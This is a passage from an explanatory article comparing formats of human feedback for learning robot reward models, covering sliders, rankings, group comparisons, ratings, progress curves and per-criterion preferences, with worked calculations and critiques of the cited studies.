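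People use sliders differently, however. One person moves the slider to the end as soon as a difference is obvious, while another saves the end for the most extreme pairs. In the model that Wilde and colleagues use, the slider position grows in proportion to the difference in reward and stays at the end once that difference reaches a personal limit. If two clips differ by 35% of the largest possible difference, someone whose limit is 70% will set the slider to 0.5, and someone whose limit is 100% will set it to 0.35. The software has to estimate each person's limit along with the weights. Pooling slider positions from many annotators without accounting for these limits would mix up how strongly people feel with how they use the slider.

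Wilde and colleagues prove that if annotators make no errors, the worst-case error after slider answers is never larger than after choices between the same pairs of clips. This is unsurprising, since the slider position includes the choice. Real annotators place sliders imprecisely, so the researchers add random noise to the position. The slider did better in a driving simulation, and two user studies with a real robot serving drinks also suggested that the robot learned more effectively from slider answers. The advantage may be smaller for a neural network that has to find its own features.

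### The arithmetic of ranking ten clips

Annotators can also give more information than a single pairwise choice by ranking several clips, which doesn't require a slider. Ranking ten clips settles 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Ten clips have 3,628,800 possible orders, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 3,628,800 ≈ 21.8 bits. Each pairwise answer gives at most one bit, so no procedure can guarantee a complete order in fewer than 22 comparisons.

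Few people could keep ten videos in mind while sorting them. The software can instead build the order from pairwise comparisons by binary insertion. It shows the annotator each new clip alongside the one in the middle of the list so far. If the annotator prefers the new clip, the software repeats this in the upper half of the list, and otherwise in the lower half, until only one place is left. The second clip needs one comparison, the third and fourth at most two each, the fifth to eighth at most three each, and the ninth and tenth at most four each. Ranking ten clips therefore takes at most 1 + 4 + 12 + 8 = 25 comparisons.

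Sorting ten clips with 25 answers yields 45 labelled pairs, but the 20 pairs that nobody judged add no new information, because a reward model that scores A above B and B above C must also score A above C. Sorting doesn't obtain more bits per answer either. A complete order of the ten clips contains 21.8 bits, while 25 answers about separate, evenly matched pairs could contain 25. Those separate pairs would cover 50 clips, but with less information about each one.

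A ranking contains some information about strength of preference. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the gap between A and C must be larger than the gap between B and C. But the order does not show whether the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C. It also does not show whether any of the clips is good, since annotators can rank ten failed attempts as easily as ten successful ones.

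Mistakes cause more trouble in a ranking than in separate pairs. If a ranking is built from 25 comparisons, and each has an independent 90% chance of being answered correctly, only 7% of rankings (0.9²⁵) will have every answer right. At 99% accuracy, 22% of rankings will still contain at least one wrong answer.

One wrong answer can also put several pairs in the wrong order. Suppose nine clips are already ranked correctly, and a tenth is better than all of them. The software first compares it with the clip in fifth place. If the annotator wrongly prefers the fifth clip, the software then compares the new clip only with those ranked below fifth. The new clip wins those comparisons and ends up just below the fifth clip, so the ranking wrongly places five clips above it. If the annotator had judged each pair separately, the same mistake would have produced only one wrong pair.

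Rankings are less fragile than the 7% figure suggests. People are most likely to confuse clips that are nearly alike, and swapping two neighbours reverses only one of the 45 pairs, so a reward model can still learn from a list that is slightly out of order.

### Sequential Preference Ranking

In *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023) use a partial ranking that needs fewer answers. They consider it too hard for people to remember several trajectories at once, so annotators still compare only two at a time, and the software changes which two it shows.

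In sequential comparison, the annotator compares each new clip with the one just before it. If clip 2 beats clip 1 and clip 3 beats clip 2, the software infers that clip 3 beats clip 1 and adds that pair to the training data. It can do this only while consecutive answers go in the same direction. If clip 2 beats both clip 1 and clip 3, the order of clips 1 and 3 is unknown.

In root comparison, the annotator compares each new clip with the best one so far, much as in Akrour and colleagues' APRIL, which used complete runs. If the new clip wins, it becomes the best, and the software ranks it above every clip the old best had beaten, directly or indirectly. The table applies Hwang and colleagues' formulas to nine answers, assuming that the clips arrive in random order, and includes the complete ranking for comparison.

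| Method | Different clips | Answers | Labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Sequential comparison | 10 | 9 | 12.1 on average |
| Root comparison | 10 | 9 | 14.1 on average |
| Complete ranking by binary insertion | 10 | At most 25 | 45 |

As sessions get longer, the number of pairs per answer approaches 1.39 for sequential comparison and 2 for root comparison. The software trains the reward model on all these pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, treating the pairs it inferred the same as those people judged.

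Root comparison produces more labels than separate pairs do, but from less information, so counting labels overstates its advantage. If ten clips are shown in random order, the tenth has only a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far, so the software can usually predict the answer. All nine answers together provide 6.2 bits, compared with up to nine bits from nine separate pairs. The shortfall is probably smaller while a policy is improving, because newer clips then have a better chance of winning.

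In simulation, root comparison nevertheless improved the average reward in walking and running tasks by 29.0% over separate pairs, and the average success rate in robot-arm tasks by 25.0%. This may be because it concentrates the labels on good behaviours, which the policy has to tell apart late in training. Hwang and colleagues also report better results and more satisfied users in experiments with human answers, and a higher success rate when a real UR-5 arm placed blocks.

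According to the project page, the most important preference criterion is the overall distance the agent moved. These methods assume that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This assumption is easy to satisfy when people judge a single visible quantity such as distance. But an annotator who switches between speed, care and smoothness could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the software would then add a pair that contradicts the annotator's preference.

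### Listwise Reward Estimation

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, build complete rankings instead. Their method, LiRE, is for offline training, in which the policy learns from stored behaviour and makes no new attempts. Annotators can answer "better", "worse" or "equal", and the software proceeds as follows:

1. It starts a list with one randomly chosen segment.
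2. It draws another segment and asks the annotator to compare it with one from the middle of the list.
3. If the two are equal, the new segment joins the other one's group. Otherwise the search continues among the better or the worse groups, as in binary insertion.
4. If the search ends without a tie, the new segment forms a group of its own.
5. After 100 answers, the software closes the list and starts another.

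Ties reduce the number of answers needed to place each segment. In the main experiments, 100 answers placed about 47 segments, because the lists had only about nine groups. The software then extracts every possible pair from each list and labels pairs from the same group as ties. This produced 11.3 pairs per answer, compared with 2.2 for Sequential Preference Ranking.

Grouping segments judged equal can hide preferences between them. The scripted annotator in these experiments called two segments equal if their true rewards differed by less than 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 250. Segments worth 100, 110 and 120 points can then end up in one group, because each is "equal" to the next, although the annotator would prefer the last to the first. When Choi and colleagues raised the threshold so that more pairs counted as ties, the benefit of ranking shrank and in one task disappeared. An annotator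 who presses "equal" too readily would presumably have the same effect.

LiRE fits the reward model with the same loss as ordinary comparisons, but changes the formula for the probability. If the clips have total scores R₁ and R₂, both positive, the probability that the first wins is

P₁ = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

The usual Bradley-Terry formula depends on the difference between the scores, while this one depends on their ratio. With scores of 2 and 1, the usual formula gives the higher-scoring clip a 73% chance of being preferred, and this one gives it 67%. With scores of 11 and 10, the usual formula still gives 73%, but this one gives 52%. To predict a clear win between two good clips, the reward model must therefore put their scores much further apart. Choi and colleagues think this helps the policy distinguish excellent behaviour from merely good behaviour.

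Both the pairs and the formula changed, so their effects need to be separated. The table shows success rates averaged over eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 scripted answers per task. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 86% of the time.

| Training of the reward model | Separate pairs, usual formula | Separate pairs, new formula | Ranked lists, usual formula | Ranked lists, new formula |
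|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 passes through the data | 40% | 54% | 46% | 75% |
| 5,000 passes | 57% | Not reported | 75% | 81% |

After short training, ranking with the usual formula adds only about 5 points, and most of the gain appears when ranking is combined with the new formula. After longer training, ranking alone adds 18 points, and the new formula adds only about 6 more. Ranking seems to help on its own, but the reward model needs enough training to benefit.

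The split also matters for one of the paper's comparisons, in which LiRE reached an average success rate of 66% with 200 answers, while separate pairs reached 44% with 1,000. LiRE used the new formula here and the separate pairs used the old one, so the result does not mean that one ranked answer is worth five ordinary ones.

Choi and colleagues tested a loss designed for whole lists as well. It comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best clip from all of them, then the best of the remainder, and so on. For three clips with the order A, B, C, the probability under the usual exponential scores is

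exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) + exp(R_C)) × exp(R_B) / (exp(R_B) + exp(R_C))

Calculating this for every possible order of a long list takes too much computing, so they used a simplified version that considers only which clip comes first. With 500 answers, this version averaged 67%, against 75% for the ordinary pairwise loss, although it did better on two sweeping tasks. A project can therefore collect rankings and keep its existing loss.

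Longer lists generally gave better policies. In a task where the arm pulls a lever, the success rate rose from 70% with separate pairs to 96% with lists of 100 answers and 99% with all 500 answers in one list. But the software needs each answer before it can choose the next question, so only one person can work on a list at a time, though five lists of 100 answers could go to five annotators.

When Choi and colleagues randomly flipped up to 30% of the scripted answers, LiRE's success rates fell less than those of separate pairs with the same formula. In the lever task, LiRE with 30% wrong answers did better than separate pairs with none. A segment in a list of 47 appears in 46 pairs, so the correct pairs can probably offset many of the wrong ones. Human errors may do more harm, because people can repeatedly misjudge the same kind of movement.

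The evidence from people is limited. One author gave 200 answers for each method on a single task, in which the arm presses a button from above. With the usual formula, the success rate was 38% for separate pairs, 41% for Sequential Preference Ranking and 78% for LiRE. With the new formula, the rates were 43%, 74% and 91%. The differences are large, but an author knows which method is expected to do best and is unusually familiar with the task. The experiment shows that a person can build useful lists this way, but it is weak evidence of how ordinary annotators would do.

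Choi and colleagues may not have compared LiRE with the stronger version of Sequential Preference Ranking. They describe their competitor as the sequential version and quote its yield of 1.39 pairs per answer, but Hwang and colleagues had got their best results from root comparison.

Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, note that earlier mathematical guarantees for learning from rankings did not improve with longer rankings and could even get worse. Their own analysis shows a benefit from each additional option. They also derive a lower limit on the remaining error, proportional to d / (K√T), where d measures the complexity of the problem, K is the largest number of options per ranking and T is the number of rounds. Doubling K halves this limit, while halving it by adding rounds takes four times as many. However, the analysis counts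 a ranking of any length as one round, so it does not account for how long a person takes to rank more clips.

### Comparing groups of clips

Comparing whole groups of clips also yields many pairs from one decision. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that sorts recorded behaviour into groups of similar movements and displays them in a circular chart. Users click on two groups to see their videos, remove or move any that don't belong, and choose the better group. Lines across the chart show past comparisons and suggested new ones on which the reward models disagree.

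If one group has five clips and the other has three, there are 15 possible pairs between them. The software uses only five, enough for every clip to appear at least once. Kompatscher and colleagues had tried using all the pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck in mediocre behaviour, possibly because someone who prefers one group to another does not necessarily prefer every clip in it to every clip in the other. A complete ranking justifies using every pair, provided the annotator's answers are consistent.

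Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried the interface and an ordinary pairwise tool. They trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to move to the right, and used height to decide close cases. After half an hour of practice, each person gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds per tool, and the policy trained for about two minutes between rounds. Half an hour of practice is a lot for 21 minutes of labelling with each tool, and would be worthwhile only in a longer project.

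| Measure | Pairwise tool | Group tool |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs in the same time | Baseline | 86.7% more |
| Pairs that contradict the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the final policy | 648 | 1,043 |
| Sessions with the better policy | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Nine of the ten people produced more pairs with the group tool. If the tools were equally fast, a result at least this strong in its favour would occur only about 1% of the time, so the gain in speed is fairly convincing for experts on this task. Part of the gain follows from the tool's design, because one decision about two groups creates several labels.

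The group tool's better policies in seven of ten sessions are much weaker evidence. A fair coin lands heads at least seven times in ten tosses 17% of the time, and seven out of ten is compatible with a tool that wins anywhere from about 35% to 93% of sessions. Each session also produced only one policy per tool, and repeated training runs can differ widely even with identical labels. Kompatscher and colleagues therefore claim no statistical significance. The study is large enough to show that experts can use the group tool and to justify a bigger trial, but it can't establish that comparing groups trains better robots, let alone that it would work for people without the experts' experience. Participants found the pairwise tool easier to use, and one who did very well with both called the group tool more mentally demanding.

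The paper's larger headline figure, a 69.34% improvement in the final reward, comes from simulated users on six tasks. The simulated user of the group tool chose its comparisons using the groups' true average rewards, which real people cannot see. This was a stand-in for a person who explores the chart and recognises good behaviour. Kompatscher and colleagues also ran a version in which every method received the same number of labelled pairs. In that version, comparing groups suggested by the software did worse than ordinary pairwise comparison. Letting the simulated user choose the groups still gave the highest average, but its lead over pairwise comparison was not statistically significant.

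## Can annotators rate single clips instead?

In the formats described so far, annotators judge which clip is better, but not whether any clip is good. In a rating format, the annotator watches one clip and gives it a score, such as 7 out of 10, or a class, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good".

### What a rating adds and what it loses

A rating requires one clip instead of two, and it can contain more information than a choice between clips. It contains at most 2.32 bits with five equally used classes and 3.32 bits with ten, compared with 1 bit for a choice. The software can also turn ratings into pairs by treating each clip as preferred to every clip in a lower class. If an annotator spreads 100 clips evenly over five classes, this gives 4,000 ordered pairs. As with rankings, most of these pairs follow from the others, since the 100 ratings contain at most 232 bits.

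Those figures assume that annotators use all the classes equally, but early in training nearly every clip is poor. If 80% of the clips end up in one class and 5% in each of the other four, a rating contains only 1.12 bits on average.

Researchers can also use ratings to judge how well training is going. If annotators still call every clip "bad" after a week, the policy needs much more improvement.

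The main drawback is that annotators have to judge each clip against a remembered standard. As with sliders, people use the scale differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. An annotator's standard can also change during a session. Suppose an annotator gives a clip 6 points, becomes stricter, and half an hour later gives a slightly better clip 5 points. The scores put the clips in the wrong order. In a comparison, the annotator judges both clips at the same time, so a change in strictness affects them equally. But neither format protects against the changes in criteria that Lyu and colleagues observed.

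### Do people score less consistently, or are scores harder to learn from?

Christiano and colleagues found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, and that comparing was easier in some domains. This was one reason they collected comparisons.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested comparisons against single-clip scores, using a scripted annotator. One reward model learned to predict which of two clips had the higher true reward, and another learned to predict each clip's true reward. Predicting comparisons worked much better on the simulated robot tasks, but neither method was consistently better on the Atari games.

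The second result suggests that exact scores can be hard for a network to learn from even when they contain no errors. A network that predicts scores has to match their size, which can vary greatly between clips, while one that predicts comparisons only has to get the differences roughly right. A different loss might solve that problem, but better instructions for annotators wouldn't. The result isn't evidence about people, because a scripted annotator never changes its standards. In the next two methods, people still give ratings, but the reward model doesn't have to reproduce them as exact numbers.

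### Rating-based reinforcement learning

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), annotators put each clip into one of several quality classes. The reward model gives every clip a total score as usual. The software then rescales these totals so the lowest in the collection becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

Next, the software divides this scale into classes. Suppose an annotator has rated ten clips and called four "bad", three "okay" and three "good". The software sorts the clips from lowest to highest predicted score and places the first boundary midway between the fourth and fifth scores. If these are 0.35 and 0.45, the boundary is 0.40. If the seventh and eighth scores are 0.66 and 0.74, the second boundary is 0.70. At this stage the software matches only the number of clips in each class, so the four lowest-scoring clips need not be the four that the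 annotator called bad. Matching the numbers also adapts the boundaries to a strict annotator. If the annotator had called eight of the ten clips bad, the first boundary would be higher.

If a clip has the rescaled score R, and class i runs from boundary Bᵢ to boundary Bᵢ₊₁, the predicted probability that the annotator chooses class i is proportional to

exp(−k (R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁))

The product in the exponent is negative when R lies between the two boundaries, so that class gets the highest probability. The constant k reflects how noisy the ratings are, with a larger k for more reliable ones. The software divides by the sum over all classes so that the probabilities add up to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the class that the annotator chose. For a clip that scores 0.5, with k = 30, the calculation gives:

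| Class | Range | Exponent | Probability | Loss if the annotator chose this class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 to 0.40 | −1.5 | 0.11 | 2.24 |
| Okay | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Good | 0.70 to 1 | −3.0 | 0.02 | 3.74 |

With only two classes, the formula simplifies to

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k (R − B₁)))

Apart from the factor k, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with a boundary in place of the second clip's score. An annotator who calls a clip good is in effect preferring it to an imaginary borderline clip, and has to remember where that borderline is.

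White and colleagues tested the method with 20 people who did not know the tasks. Seven judged clips of Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner; seven judged clips of a simulated swimmer; and six taught Hopper, another simulated robot, to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds and 30 minutes comparing pairs of them, in random order. Ratings had only two classes, so a rating, like a choice between two clips, could provide at most one bit of information.

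| Average | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per minute | 14.0 | 8.7 |
| Seconds per label | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Clips judged per minute | 14.0 | 17.4 |
| Labels in 30 minutes | 421 | 261 |

People produced about 60% more labels when rating clips than when comparing them, although they viewed more clips when comparing. The difference was largest for Cheetah, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. White and colleagues attribute this mainly to pairs that looked very similar. Rating's advantage may be smaller with other pairs or other people, since Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed only three to five seconds per comparison.

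The policies trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. For Cheetah, the averages were similar, partly because one person's ratings led to a very poor policy. Ratings did better when White and colleagues looked only at the best three participants in each task, but this result deserves little weight because a project can't know in advance which annotators will get the best results. Both formats worked for the backflip, and the researchers thought the best policy trained on ratings came closer to what they wanted.

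In the questionnaires, participants found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging than ratings, but they liked the two formats equally. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

The study probably understates what ratings can do, because two classes may be too few. In a separate test, one of the researchers rated Cheetah clips using two to eight classes, with three training runs for each number of classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. With scripted ratings, adding classes improved the performance of a simulated walking robot but worsened that of a four-legged one. White and colleagues suspect that the class boundaries they gave the scripted annotator caused the decline. They did not measure whether people's ratings drifted over the half hour, and they name fatigue and inconsistency as open problems.

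### R4: learning only from the order of the classes

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that White and colleagues' loss pulls all the clips in a class towards the same score, the middle of the class's range. The formula does this only for the inner classes. It pulls clips in the lowest class towards 0 and clips in the highest class towards 1. In both cases, the loss tends to shrink the differences in score between clips in the same class, even though the annotator never called those clips equal.

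Their own method, Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4), avoids boundaries altogether:

1. An annotator puts clips into numbered classes, with 0 for the worst.
2. The software draws one clip at random from each class.
3. The reward model gives each of these clips a total score.
4. The software ranks the clips by score, starting with 0 for the lowest.
5. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its class number.
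6. The software adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, and draws again.

The draw contains exactly one clip from each class, so a correct ranking matches the class numbers and the loss is zero. In Kharyal and colleagues' example, the annotator puts three clips into classes 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1.

| Clip | Annotator's class | Predicted rank | Squared difference |
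|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.667. The reward model scores the first and third clips in the wrong order, so training raises the first clip's score relative to the third's.

A small change in a score usually leaves ordinary ranks unchanged, but occasionally it makes two clips suddenly swap places, so a loss based on these ranks has no slope for training to follow. R4 instead uses *soft ranks*, which change gradually with the scores. For scores of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the soft ranks are 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

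Kharyal and colleagues prove that if the ratings contain no errors, the reward functions that minimise this loss are exactly those that put every clip in a higher class above every clip in a lower one. The annotator's true reward function is always among them. They also show that White and colleagues' loss doesn't guarantee this. But many other reward functions may satisfy the same condition, and the proof does not establish which one training will find.

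If the ratings contain errors, the loss fits the average rating a clip would receive, so mistakes that are equally common in both directions tend to cancel out. In a test on one simulated task, the researchers moved a share of the scripted ratings into a neighbouring class. R4 did about as well with 80% of its ratings moved as White and colleagues' method did with 10%. Averaging does not remove consistent errors, such as those of an annotator who always overrates fast movements.

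R4 also loses one of the attractions of ratings, because it uses only the order of the classes. If an annotator rates every clip bad, there is only one class, so the loss has nothing to correct and the reward model learns nothing from the labels, although the researchers can still see from them that the robot is failing.

R4 was tested on six simulated tasks with a scripted annotator. In four tasks, it produced better final policies than White and colleagues' method and three comparison-based methods. In three tasks, it also learned faster than all of them. Each method received the same number of labels. Kharyal and colleagues note that this favours the comparison-based methods in one respect, because a person would have to watch twice as many clips to label them. But the scripted annotator chose from at least ten classes, so a single rating could contain far more information than a choice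 between two clips. It also rated clips without error, which a person could hardly do with so many classes.

### Eight people with their own scales

Kharyal and colleagues then asked eight people to rate clips of two simulated robots. Seven rated Reacher, a two-jointed arm that had to move its tip to a target and stay there, and six rated Hopper, which had to hop forward. Participants chose how many classes to use, and could add a new lowest class if a clip was worse than any in the current one. They could also replay or skip clips.

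The annotators used between four and twelve classes, with averages of 6.2 for Reacher and 6.6 for Hopper. They filled the classes very unevenly, and some people put only a single clip in certain classes. R4 draws one clip from every class each time, so a clip alone in its class appears in every draw, while a clip in a class of 50 appears in one draw out of 50 on average. A careless rating that leaves a clip alone in its class can therefore have a large influence on R4.

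People often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same true reward. Kharyal and colleagues see this as evidence of preferences that the reward formula leaves out, but some of the variation may be inconsistency, and the study can't separate the two. Participants used their own rating scales, but much of the order on those scales came from the researchers' instructions. For Hopper, the instructions described four levels of quality: falling at once, standing briefly, hopping once, and hopping several times in a row.

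The researchers did not pool the ratings. They trained five reward models on 100 ratings from each person, and one policy on each reward model. Measured by the true reward, the average results were:

| Task | R4 | White and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher (closer to zero is better) | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopper (higher is better) | 1,410 | 724 |

Both differences were statistically significant. R4 therefore made better use of these ratings, but nobody in the study compared pairs, so the study can't show that people should rate clips instead of comparing them. It also doesn't show how to combine ratings from annotators whose scales differ, and Kharyal and colleagues warn against comparing raw ratings between people without adjusting for those differences.

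Participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, with 7 the heaviest. This average covers at most five people, because the researchers introduced the questionnaire only after the first three had finished. It combines low scores for effort, hurry and insecurity with a more modest rating of 4.9 out of 7 for their own success. Rating clips was evidently not a strain, but without a comparison task we don't know whether it was easier than comparing them.

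### Rating moments instead of whole clips

Like a comparison, a rating of a whole clip does not show which part of it was good or bad. Reward sketching, which Cabi and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses this by replacing the single number with a curve. The annotator draws the curve over the length of a video to show how far the robot has got towards its goal at each moment, giving what Kharyal and colleagues describe as a continuous signal of progress. If an arm grasps a block and then drops it, the curve might stay near zero during the approach, climb as the gripper closes, and fall when the block drops. The reward model then receives a target for every moment and has less to infer.

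The method suits tasks with a clear goal. Progress is harder to draw for a robot that only has to walk gracefully, and a curve that shows only progress would look the same for a gentle and a rough grasp. People's curves, like their ratings, may also differ in scale. One person may draw a secure grasp at half the full height and another at four fifths.

People can rate only the moments that strike them as important, instead of every moment. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this in virtual reality, with live behaviour rather than recorded clips. The 44 participants sorted objects in a virtual workshop while a robot carried crates around them. They gave a thumbs up or down for whether the robot had kept enough distance. One group could open the question whenever they liked, and the other had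 to answer after every third delivery.

| Average per person | Rated when they chose | Rated when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of thumbs up | 78% | 93% |

The prompts produced nearly twice as many ratings without a clear increase in workload. But unprompted ratings agreed much better with how safe people later said they had felt. Someone who feels uneasy as the robot passes may no longer be thinking about it when a prompt appears a minute later.

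Two features of the experiment probably made the prompted ratings look worse. The prompts appeared just after the robot had completed a delivery, which may have encouraged a favourable answer. The robot also always stopped one metre away from people, so "enough distance" was in a sense always true. But some people never give voluntary ratings, so a robot would learn nothing from them. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four such participants.

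### A score and a preference from the same person

In *RoboArena*, people both rated and compared attempts by real robot arms, which makes it possible to see how often the two formats disagree. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and ran two policies on each, one after the other, from closely matched starting positions. They gave each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, based on the furthest point the robot reached in the task. They then said which policy they preferred, using any criteria they liked, and explained why in writing.

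In about 67 of the 612 pairs (11%), the preference did not match the scores. The evaluator either preferred one of two policies with equal scores or preferred the policy with the lower score. In one pair, both robots moved a computer mouse to the right place and earned the same score, but one did it on the first attempt while the other dropped the mouse on the way. In another, neither robot put a cloth on a screwdriver, but one put the cloth down nearby.

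The remaining 89% should not count as independent confirmation, because the same person scored and compared the same attempts. An evaluator who has given one attempt 80 points and the other 40 is unlikely to prefer the one with 40.

The researchers also tested which kind of answer ranks policies more accurately. To build a reference ranking, they had evaluators run the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. They then averaged each policy's progress scores and tried to reproduce the resulting ranking from the original pairs alone. Average progress scores from those pairs came close. Preferences came closest, but only with a ranking method that accounts for differences in task difficulty and for policies being better at some kinds of task than others.

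The reference ranking itself consists of progress scores, so if anything the test favoured scores. It could not reward preferences that took hesitation or a clumsy grasp into account. Preferences still did best, possibly because of the choice of tasks. A policy that happens to get several hard tasks will have a low average score, whereas in a comparison both policies face the same task. With only seven policies to rank, though, small differences between the methods mean little.

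The researchers recommend reporting both measures. That seems sensible, since an evaluator who has already watched two attempts can score each one quickly. Scores are needed to show whether the better policy completed the task, and preferences to capture how it moved. However, the study did not train a reward model on either kind of answer.

### Ratings and comparisons with simulated errors

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback, including ratings and comparisons, in ten simulated environments. Scripted annotators supplied all the answers.

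| Feedback | What the program provided |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on the clip's total reward |
| Comparison | Which of two clips earned more reward |
| Demonstration | A clip of a well-trained policy doing the task |
| Correction | A better continuation from the same starting state |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive preference | Which of two such groups has the higher reward |

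For each type, the researchers generated 10,000 clips or groups and trained a reward model on the answers. When the answers contained no errors, every type could produce competitive policies in some environments. The two descriptive types generally did best, and comparisons had no special advantage. It is hard to see how a person would supply such descriptions, because a group might consist of joint angles and motor commands that mean nothing to somebody watching a video. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them from people would be difficult.

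They then added errors by randomly shifting the rewards or scores behind the answers. A rating of 6 might become a 5 or an 8. A comparison flipped if the shifts changed which clip had the higher reward, which happened mostly with clips of similar quality. As the errors grew, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those trained on descriptions.

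The policies often performed better than these correlations would suggest. Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how closely a reward model matched the true reward and how well the resulting policy performed, and small errors sometimes improved the policy. Similarly, on a running task in Kharyal and colleagues' results, R4's reward model agreed less well with the true reward than PEBBLE's, a comparison-based method, but R4's policy earned about 60% more reward. A reward model can apparently misjudge many clips and still produce a useful policy.

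None of this can settle whether people should rate or compare, because the researchers decided how many errors each format would contain and set them at levels they considered comparable. A team choosing a format needs to know whether people make more errors when they rate, and Christiano and colleagues' experience suggests that they do. Researchers could fit a separate noise level to each format, but they would need answers from people.

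The simulated errors were also independent of one another, whereas a tired annotator who becomes stricter lowers a whole series of ratings, and two annotators who use the scale differently disagree about almost every clip. Metz and colleagues note that their method may also underestimate mouse slips and misunderstandings, because these can reverse even an obvious comparison. They call for human studies to find realistic error levels.

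The simulation also left out the time each label takes. At the speeds White and colleagues measured, 10,000 ratings would take one person about 12 hours, and 10,000 comparisons about 19.

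## What do separate criteria and written reasons add?

A comparison or rating gives one overall verdict, and sometimes no overall verdict is clearly right. Torne and colleagues give the example of a robot arm putting toast on a plate. In one attempt, the robot picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In the other, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Two annotators who agree about what happened could reasonably give opposite answers because they weigh hygiene and dropped food differently. The reward model is then trained on contradictory labels.

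### Asking about fixed criteria

One solution is to ask about each quality separately, which Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) call attribute feedback. Their platform, *Uni-RLHF*, collects this and other kinds of feedback on recorded behaviour. They tested attribute feedback on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. Crowd workers watched 4,000 pairs of four-second clips and, for each of five qualities, decided which clip showed more of it or whether the two were equal.

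| Criterion | Which clip shows more of it? |
|---|---|
| Speed | The one in which the robot moves farther to the right |
| Stride | The one in which its feet get farther apart |
| Leg preference | The one in which the left leg leads and drags the right |
| Torso height | The one in which the torso is higher on average |
| Humanness | The one in which it moves more like a person |

For these questions, annotators choose the clip that shows more of a quality, and that may not be the better clip. For example, a robot that walks normally belongs in the middle of the leg-preference scale, between robots that drag one leg or the other. Whoever uses the robot decides later whether a long stride is desirable, so the annotators don't have to.

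A network learns from these answers to give each clip five scores between 0 and 1, using the Bradley-Terry formula separately for each criterion. The user then sets a target for each score, and the software treats the clip closer to these targets as the preferred one. Suppose there are only two criteria, speed and torso height, and clip A scores 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for torso height, while clip B scores 0.6 and 0.5.

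| Target (speed, torso height) | Distance of A from target | Distance of B from target | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | B |

The same human answers therefore produce different preferences for different targets. The software trains a reward model on these artificial preferences, and both the reward model and the policy take the target as an extra input.

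Yuan and colleagues ran the trained policy for 1,000 time steps with a new target every 200 steps, and the robot's measured speed and torso height changed accordingly. They also asked five people to pick the most and least human-like of three clips, which the policy had produced with humanness targets of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0. All five picked the 1.0 clip as the most human-like, and four picked the 0.1 clip as the least. If all five had guessed at random, the chance of them all picking the 1.0 clip as the most human-like would have been 1 in 243. But they all saw the same three clips, so the result may not hold for other clips.

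The experiment shows that a policy can learn several criteria from crowd workers' answers, even one as vague as humanness. Yuan and colleagues did not train a policy on overall verdicts, so we can't tell from the experiment whether asking about separate criteria works better.

### Letting annotators name the criteria

Somebody has to write a fixed list before seeing everything the robot will do wrong. In Freeform Preference Learning, the method that Torne and colleagues propose, annotators can add criteria as they go:

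1. The annotator watches videos of two complete attempts side by side.
2. The annotator types the criteria that seem to matter, such as "speed" or "cleanliness".
3. For each criterion, the annotator picks the better attempt or marks the two as equivalent.
4. A vision-language model receives images from an attempt and a question such as "What is the score for speed?", and learns to answer with a number.
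5. The software applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each criterion separately and adds up the losses.
6. The trained reward model scores every recorded attempt on a chosen list of criteria.
7. The policy learns to reproduce each attempt when given the task and that attempt's scores. To get good behaviour, the user asks for high scores.

The reward model takes the criterion as text input, so it can use what it has already learned about language. If one annotator writes "fast" and another writes "efficient", both sets of answers can help it score speed. With a separate network for each criterion, somebody would have to merge the synonyms first.

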